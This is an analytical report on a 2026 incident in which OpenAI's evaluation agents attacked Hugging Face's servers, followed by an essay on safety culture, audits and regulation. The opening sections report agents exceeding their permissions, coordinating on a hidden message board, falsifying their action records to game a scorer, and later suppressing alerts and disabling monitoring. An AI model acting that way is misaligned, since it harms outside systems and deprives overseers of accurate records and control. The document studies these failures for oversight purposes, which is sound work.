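Some agents refused to take part. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent soon joined in. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

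The anti-scheming study of 2025 trained models to refuse and report the problem in situations much like this one. It is unclear whether the internal model had any such training, because OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training from the outside report. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, it found that giving models the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested these measures on the kind of attack it already knew about.

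### What staff knew, and why the test continued

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

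OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that when agents are being tested on breaking into software, an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere may look like a sign of success. In this incident, however, the agents were attacking OpenAI's systems instead of the software they had been given.

Staff had a second chance on 5 July, when they found that someone had created unauthorised accounts on the shared service and taken administrator control of it. They shut the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the weakness to the software's maker the next day. This was competent security work, but when OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The on-call staff had known about the board since 27 June, and another team had seen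 signs of it in May.

The company as a whole had enough information to recognise the danger, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not. They seem to have treated the takeover as a software weakness they could fix, rather than as evidence about what their agents were inclined to do. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

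Staff were evidently able to stop the agents, since they took the whole service offline on 5 July. It is less clear who had the authority to cancel a test because an agent's behaviour was worrying. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. If staff had stopped the run in June, OpenAI would have lost some test results and a few days. They could have thought this worthwhile without believing that an attack was likely, but someone had to feel entitled to make the decision.

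### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for six days in late July and August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The visit was originally planned for two days. For the first two stays, the investigators had only about 285 records, selected by OpenAI by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, and concluded that their records covered agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Wijk and colleagues revised their report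 considerably as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them more time and records, because it could have let them publish what they had after two days.

METR and Redwood's main contribution was to explain the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to find the solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators had also thought the agents were after answers. METR and Redwood found that learning how to trick the scorer was the more important motive. This affects what a company should do next, because hiding the answers would stop an agent that wants to steal them but not one that already has the answer and wants to make it look honest.

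They also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records, about 7 per cent, contained false entries, all of them small and obvious experiments. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and seldom showed interest in deceiving people. But a method that fools a scorer could also fool a human investigator, and the three could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

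Three investigators working for six days would each have had to read about 72 records a day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. No one had a better option in the time available, but the choice was uncomfortable because Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It once failed to make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

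OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some wording and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

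### Questions the investigators could not ask

The agreement with OpenAI set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed to their behaviour.

All seven are about the agents and the test. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

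The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 27 June fell within that period, but the investigators' questions did not cover how staff responded to it. Almost everything the public knows about who received a warning and what they did with it therefore comes from OpenAI. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

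Some of these limits are defensible. OpenAI was still investigating, and three outsiders could not have examined the whole company in six days. Limiting the work to the agents' behaviour let them examine that reasonably well. But OpenAI could have arranged a second inquiry into its staff's decisions once the emergency was over. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted laws requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents.

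### OpenAI's remedies and its critics

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account on its website it writes that they "should have". The shorter account is franker on this point, but it omits the alert of 27 June, the most embarrassing part of the story.

The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. It has reduced internet access from its research systems and is adding separate layers of containment so that no single weakness lets an agent escape. It also paused some of its training, as described in the previous section.

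Under the most important new rule, when the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. The alert of 27 June was not a false alarm, so the rule would have required a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe.

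OpenAI's critics first complained about secrecy. In July the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's first statement was more a publicity announcement than an apology. The August report answered much of this criticism by giving a day-by-day account of how OpenAI's own staff missed the warnings, which few companies would publish.

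A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) attributes this view to researchers. OpenAI seems to accept it, since its plan also covers alignment training and incident response. But most of the remedies are promises about work in progress, and METR and Redwood had no mandate to check them.

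### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance (a danger to the community at large) and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these allegations.

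OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. In a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards since July, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. Other developers have had similar incidents, including Anthropic, whose models breached three organisations, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's staff carried on despite warnings.

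The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made only 27 such incidents public. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. If both figures are right, outsiders knew about no more than a third of the incidents and would have had little chance of judging whether the July incident was an exception. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to examine that question.

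The complaint also addresses how well the new safeguards work. California alleges that when an agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection was much faster than in the summer, when agents spent more than a week on the internet before OpenAI realised what they were doing. The human response would still have taken about four times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts, although this alert may not have counted as one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

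OpenAI's timeline supports the claim that it missed clear warnings, but doesn't show that a preference for growth was the cause. Poor communication between teams and unclear authority would have produced much the same sequence of events, and a company can have these problems without anyone choosing speed over safety. But rushed companies often leave such problems unfixed. Staff messages from around 27 June and 7 July might settle the question if they show whether anyone wanted to stop the tests and what objections they met.

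A court can order a company to hand over such messages and an invited auditor can't, which may be the most useful thing about the case. The fines are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 together, roughly the value of the free computing the outside investigators used. A court could count violations differently and arrive at far more. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models.

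### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, that he received nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for looking at an executive's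 email. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR they had violated policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their contact with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, in which they asked it to keep working with outside assessors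 and to preserve its ability to monitor models. It signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or the private affairs of former employees. A company is also entitled to dismiss someone who gives away confidential material, even to a safety organisation. But OpenAI has made a serious accusation without saying what the three researchers did. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment. They may trust the company's account or be afraid to question it.

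The effect on auditors depends only partly on who is right. METR and Redwood could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to know what to ask for, and they learned much of this from staff. Researchers explained how OpenAI had put together the first, incomplete set of records. One helped them check nearly 19 million further entries from the shared service for hidden messages. Several told them the models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreement did not cover May, so staff who kept strictly to the seven questions might not have mentioned this.

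Fear among staff can quickly reduce an auditor's chance of hearing about a fault. Suppose that five engineers know about one, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. The auditor then has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7^5). If the engineers become more careful and each one's chance falls to 15 per cent, the auditor's chance drops to 56 per cent. If only one engineer knows, it drops from 30 per cent to 15 per cent. The most serious problems may be the ones that few people understand, and an engineer who is the only possible source can't expect to stay anonymous.

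The three researchers said in their letter that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and no one has measured the effect. But Korbak's account would worry a careful employee even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him, because it doesn't make clear what is and isn't allowed. OpenAI could reduce that worry without discussing the three cases, by telling staff in writing what they may share with an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. An engineer who notices agents leaving each other notes again could then tell an assessor without having to guess whether doing so might get them fired.

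## Safety culture in nuclear power and at Boeing

One incident can't show whether better norms would have led OpenAI's staff to stop their hacking test after the alert in June 2026, but nuclear power and aviation have much longer records. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants after a serious accident in 1979, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. Boeing employees checked the design of the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator and the aircraft passed, but two 737 MAX planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

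People in both industries use "safety culture" to mean the values and behaviour that determine whether an organisation puts safety first when other goals compete with it. In AI companies, safety culture is the unwritten part of internal norms.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread contradictory instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that staff had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. Important safety information inside the system never reached the people who could have acted on it.

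A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and that the industry should set and police its own, higher standards. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO. INPO describes its current work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

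INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A full review takes a team of roughly 18 to 25 people, some of whom do the same jobs at other companies' plants. They watch crews respond to simulated emergencies and review maintenance, engineering, training and leadership. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected operators to provide another 650 people for short visits in 2025. INPO's budget of about $110 million comes mainly from its 22 members, who contribute about $5 million each on average.

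After a visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the team gives this rating privately to the company's chief executive. Plants rated 3 or 4 often had leaders who set low standards and staff who didn't criticise their own work enough. No plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

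INPO has no legal power, but a company that ignores it faces growing pressure. INPO's chief executive talks to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and as a last resort can suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to do this. Suspension would have made it hard for the company to get insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer sponsored by the utilities, reads INPO's reports. INPO's findings also affect the insurance rates its members pay.

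The operators have a strong reason to care about each other's plants. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has little respect for the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made them realize that the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear liability law, had in effect made them one another's insurers. INPO gives a similar but broader explanation, that one company's actions affect the whole industry.

### The regulator and the secret reports

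The NRC inspects plants itself, issues licences and fines companies that break the rules. It keeps inspectors permanently at the plants. Under procedures from 1990, these inspectors had to read INPO's reports on site, but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. If INPO discovers a violation that the company should have reported to the NRC, INPO makes sure the NRC hears of it.

INPO says confidentiality makes its inspections more useful. It told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal agencies for Congress, that if the reports were public, staff would speak less openly and companies would defend themselves and aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. The evidence from Gujarat's factories supports part of this argument, since a company that expects punishment for a bad report has a reason to want a false one. But outsiders can't check whether INPO's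 private ratings are accurate.

Private inspections can also weaken public ones. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations at the time. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar, more thorough ones.

GAO also found that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 180 notices over the same period, so it withheld roughly 6 per cent of those it might have published. One of the withheld notices concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. The operators knew about the problem, but the public did not get the notice. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO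 had done.

### Fewer shutdowns, but no comparison group

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) a year, according to INPO, and by 2007 most plants had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

These are large improvements, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed to them. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. Operators also had more experience by then.

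Plant operators also had a commercial reason to improve. The typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in the early 1980s, and the median was above 91 per cent in 2007, so a reactor of the same size generated about 44 per cent more electricity. Preventing a scram protects revenue as well as people, so some of this progress might have happened without INPO.

Better evidence would come from problems that INPO singled out. Failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the scrams they caused rose from about two a year across the industry to around five. INPO began special visits in 2004, and by 2007 it reported that the trend had stabilised and might be improving. The visits may have helped, but INPO starts them when results are unusually bad, and some bad periods end by themselves. INPO's later record is also mixed, as scrams increased in late 2023 and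 early 2024 after two years of record lows.

Scram counts miss dangers that develop slowly. In 2002 INPO, which had been inspecting American plants for about two decades, reported on serious corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and blamed it partly on poor safety culture. INPO had every plant discuss the case with its managers, and in 2005 it added its written principles of safety culture to its inspection standards.

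Davis-Besse had also shown the limits of inspections that focus mainly on management. In 1984 an NRC team examined how the plant was run but missed the potential for extensive equipment failures, which later disabled a safety-related water system. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the hardware first and looked for management failings behind any faults. The same lesson could apply to AI companies, where an assessor who interviews staff about their commitment to safety still needs someone to check whether the classifiers are switched on.

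### How the 737 MAX passed its checks

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from its rival Airbus, which had announced a new version of its A320. Changing the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant, so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training.

The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first MCAS had a minor role, limited to rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing later gave it more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could set it off. In the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't override it.

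The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had authorised Boeing employees to act for it, and they produced much of the safety analysis of their own employer's aircraft. Barkett and colleagues cite an investigation by a House of Representatives committee, which found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certification.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing justified MCAS by pointing to the successful use of the same subsystem in a military tanker, the KC-46. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. Each change to MCAS during development was also assessed as acceptable. A series of approvals like this can comply with the process without anyone asking whether the combined result is safe.

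INPO also has industry staff do the checking, so that practice alone doesn't fully explain the crashes. An INPO inspector on loan from another operator gains little from being lenient, and that operator may suffer if the plant has an accident. But a Boeing employee who found a serious fault could delay their own employer's product. The NRC also inspected nuclear operators separately, whereas the FAA left much of the checking of the MAX to Boeing.

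Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless worked together under delegation for decades, generally with success. Barkett and colleagues argue that the trust this created had come to replace checking.

### When risky practice becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, and called it the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety rule or accept a warning sign, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the practice as normal. Even careful, honest people can do this, because they may believe the system is safe if it has worked so far.

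On earlier space shuttle flights, engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather. Those who wanted to delay now had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they lost the argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

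The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th launch. The 24 earlier successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of disaster as high as 12 per cent per flight (0.883^24 is about 0.05). Those flights would therefore have been weak evidence that the shuttle was safe even if the seals had not been damaged, and the damage made that evidence weaker.

Barkett and colleagues name four conditions that encourage this drift: pressure to deliver, past success that people mistake for proof of safety, information that gets stuck in one part of an organisation, and overseers who become too close to those they oversee. They cite a review of 33 studies that found these patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review covered studies that had applied the concept of drift, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The three disasters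 in their paper can show how drift happens, as they acknowledge, but not how often it ends in disaster. Many organisations may work under the same conditions without an accident.

### Measuring culture before an accident

Investigators usually recognise normalised deviance only after a disaster, so it would be useful to measure a company's safety culture beforehand. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear plants. Teams of experts observe work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and study past decisions. They assess, for example, whether leaders are committed to safety and whether employees understand the risks and report problems.

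Such surveys measure what researchers call safety climate, the staff's shared impression of how much safety matters where they work. Researchers can compare the scores with accident records, but a link between the two doesn't prove that a good climate prevents accidents, because an earlier accident may have lowered the score.

Suppose staff at 100 equally careful factories rate the safety climate at 4 out of 5. Twenty of the factories then have an accident through bad luck, and their staff lower the rating to 3.5. A survey taken now would find a worse climate at the factories that had accidents, even though climate had no effect on which ones had them. Researchers can avoid this error by surveying staff first and counting accidents afterwards. They would still have to consider other causes, such as a company's wealth, which could give it both newer machines and more satisfied staff.

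Accident records are also an imperfect guide to the worst dangers, because most workplace accidents are minor. A company that prevents falls and cuts hasn't necessarily made a nuclear meltdown or an escaped AI agent less likely.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI developers could be required to present evidence of their safety culture or score well in an independent assessment. This seems worth trying as a way to find problems, but requiring a good score would be more doubtful, because staff could learn which answers help their employer. An assessor would do better to look at what happened the last time someone asked to stop a test or delay a release.

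Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as software that a company can install. In the experiments they cite, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent wasn't authentic or the rest of the team regarded it as a formality. They argue that an organisation needs to agree in advance to let a safety concern decide the matter. OpenAI made such an agreement with its new rule that staff should pause work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Under this rule, staff would not first have to persuade others to stop, as the Morton Thiokol engineers tried and failed to do.

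### Does the comparison hold for AI companies?

Kroll and colleagues see familiar warning signs in the technology industry, including constant rush and reluctance to hear bad news. They compare it with Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in an internal test that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. xAI removed capability limits that its own model had exceeded, which looks uncomfortably similar, though new evidence can be a good reason to change a limit.

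Barkett and colleagues admit that they can't prove that AI companies are normalising deviance, because a company that loosens its safety policy may have learned that the old version was badly designed. They propose to tell the two apart by what prompts the change. Learning should follow new information about safety, while normalisation should follow events in the competition between companies. By this test, Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause is some evidence of normalisation, because the company's main argument was about rivals. But Anthropic also cited what it had learned about its ambiguous thresholds, and it announced the change openly, whereas in Vaughan's account people typically don't notice that their standards have slipped.

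AI companies also know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and some employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the pressures remain the same. Their argument is plausible, and OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after an alert is consistent with it, but they don't measure how far any AI company has drifted.

INPO's methods would be harder to transfer to AI than Vaughan's warning. Nuclear operators have settled limits to work with. Designers must show, for instance, that they expect a reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors that only just met this standard would expect one such accident a century. Wasil and colleagues propose similar thresholds for AI as illustrations, but no one can yet calculate the risks reliably enough to say whether a model meets them. An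 engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the damage, but staff at an AI company may disagree about whether strange behaviour is a warning or just how the model works.

AI systems also change much faster than reactors, so an inspection every two years would miss several generations of models. Since 2014, INPO has also monitored plants continuously between visits, with one person following about six plants. An AI version of INPO would need something closer to this monitoring, or to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to accept.

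The biggest obstacle is that an accident at one AI company doesn't harm the others in the way an accident at one nuclear operator does. A disaster at one company might lead to strict laws for all of them, which gives them some common interest. But customers might also switch to a rival, and California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company that lent its best engineers to inspect a competitor would help that competitor and slow its own work, and both companies would worry about trade secrets.

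A law could create a shared interest in safety by making all large developers contribute to the damages after a major accident. If five companies split the damages equally and one caused $10 billion of harm, the other four would owe $2 billion each, so the companies would have a good reason to inspect one another beforehand. But the company at fault would also pay only $2 billion, which would weaken its reason to be careful. The law would therefore need to charge riskier companies more, much as INPO's findings affect insurance rates.

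Even with shared costs, an AI version of INPO would lack a regulator like the NRC behind it. INPO can keep its reports secret partly because public inspectors visit the same plants and can punish violations. Barkett and colleagues recommend independent investigators for AI who would publish their findings in full, as American air crash investigators do, and a system for staff to report problems anonymously. These measures would give the public some of the information that confidential inspections withhold, but they would not give anyone the power to shut down a dangerous system, which the nuclear industry's regulator has had from the start.

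## How experts rank the three, and a worked model of combining them

AI has no accident record comparable to that of nuclear power or aviation, so researchers have asked experts which safety measures they expect to work. In the most relevant survey, experts ranked audits first, with whistleblower protection close behind and technical measures lower.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports the views of 76 experts on 27 measures. Only one in four of the 303 people invited took part. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

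The experts said how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce the risks they knew about, and whether it was technically feasible. They judged a broad range of measures to be effective and feasible. In every area of risk, more than 60 per cent agreed that three measures would be effective: third-party audits before release, risk assessments before release, and sharing reports of safety incidents. Because the experts approved of so many measures, it is hard to tell from these ratings which ones they would prioritise. They also had to choose a top ten, which is more informative.

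| Measure | Approach | Experts who put it in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits of models | Audits | 64% |
| Incident reports | Useful to all three | 55% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Internal norms | 54% |
| Governance structures | Internal norms | 49% |
| Filtering | Technical | 42% |
| Robustness against attacks | Technical | 33% |
| Training models to be harmless | Technical | 17% |

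Someone choosing ten of the 27 measures at random would include any particular one 37 per cent of the time. The experts chose robustness slightly less often than that, and harmlessness training less than half that often. The order at the top is less certain, because audits beat whistleblower protection by 49 experts to 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts' comments suggest that the high ranking of audits depends on certain conditions. One wrote that audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and models that fail stay off the market. Another thought that limits on risk would work if legitimate third parties set them. Experts also worried about leaving risk management to the companies, which have conflicts of interest.

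The experts gave these answers in 2024, when they had not seen Anthropic's filters withstand 1,700 hours of attacks, or a skilled auditing team do worse than chance at finding models that deliberately underperformed. They might now rank filters higher and have more doubts about audits that look for deception.

### What newer reviews say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger study, in which 272 experts judged how severe various risks were, who was most vulnerable, and who should take responsibility. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that.

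This gap limits how far the results can guide spending. The researchers point out that a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce might call for a halt to development, while a moderate risk might be very easy to fix. A ranking by severity alone would put the catastrophic risk first even if spending on it achieved nothing.

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues. It assesses the evidence for many individual measures but doesn't rank the three approaches or make policy recommendations. It calls content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks still get through. The success rate of attacks on safeguards in general has been falling but remains relatively high. Methods for more rigorously verifying a model's safety rely on assumptions, and models built with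 them rarely perform as well as others.

There is less evidence on the other two approaches. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety policies, partly because no standardised external audits exist. They considered it too early to say how new laws in Europe, South Korea and California will affect companies' practices or the resulting risks. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the governance of AI agents as a new field in which developers and countries agree less than they do on more established AI risks.

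The 2024 experts preferred audits to filters, although the evidence for filters is now better. This may be because filters are easier to test, since a researcher can attack one thousands of times in a week but can't repeat an audit of a company under identical conditions. The experts may also have been thinking about what companies lacked, and many companies already used filters. Both explanations are reasons not to treat the experts' ranking as a measure of how much each approach reduces risk, though neither shows that the experts were wrong.

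### Why expert opinion is not evidence of results

The experts in 2024 were making predictions. Learning whether audits reduce harm requires measuring the harm with and without them, as the researchers in Gujarat did for factory pollution. Their trial also showed that the same audit firms can report far more honestly under different rules. An expert who rates "third-party audits" highly may be imagining a well-paid auditor with full access and no need to please the company. Auditors hired by the company rarely work under those conditions.

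Agreement among experts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 76 people base their opinions on the same five studies, the evidence is still only those five studies. Three quarters of the people invited didn't answer, and those who did may have been more interested in regulation than the rest.

Expert opinion is still useful for deciding what to test and for noticing missing conditions. For example, the comment that an audit needs a definition of acceptable risk describes the main weakness of New York's hiring law well. But a government with money for a trial would learn more from the trial than from another survey.

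### Three views of what should come first

The case for putting research first is that auditors can't certify a property that nobody knows how to measure. If they can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, a law that requires them to check will only produce reports that don't answer the question. Money should therefore go first to better tests and safer training methods.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) accepts much of this. He lists what a regulator would ideally know about AI and biological weapons, including which steps AI can help with, which attackers it would help and by how much, and whether anything can stop them from stealing the model. He considers heavy investment in such research a partial solution.

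But Karnofsky also argues against waiting for the research. He thinks it could easily take decades to mature, and that some questions may have no good answer until clearly dangerous models exist. He notes that people have used the field's immaturity to argue both for delaying AI and for delaying regulation. AI agents that do safety research might speed it up, but the agents Anthropic tested could only work on faults that someone already knew how to score.

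Karnofsky would have companies adopt rough safety commitments early and improve them with experience, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous a commitment is and more on how often the company revises it and resolves its open questions. The number of revisions is a poor test, because Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause was also a revision. Whether the company has resolved the open questions is a better one. Anthropic loosened its promise without first resolving the ambiguity in the thresholds that the promise depended on.

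People who rank audits first point out that companies can't be taken at their word about their own products. Brundage adds that suspicion between competitors may lead them to cut corners, so a company that could prove it was being careful might make its rivals more willing to be careful too. Brundage and colleagues see auditors as a counterweight to commercial incentives. Auditors who work with several companies can also spread good safety methods from one to another.

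An auditor can find only what existing methods detect and what the company reveals, and a clean report on a dangerous model may do more harm than no report. These limits are a serious objection to relying on audits to find hidden deception, but a much weaker objection to auditing simple promises, such as whether a filter covers all traffic. Brundage would combine audits with fines for companies that break safety standards and incentives to report mistakes honestly.

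The argument for putting culture first is that people who don't care about safety will turn every other measure into box-ticking. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because its skilled engineers had programmed them to cheat by running more cleanly when they detected a test. Jan Leike took a similar view of priorities when he left OpenAI.

Nobody knows how to create a good safety culture on demand, and outsiders can't easily tell a real one from one staged for their benefit. AI lacks some of the things that support safety culture in other industries. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company, possibly years later. Staff at AI companies also disagree about how large the risks are.

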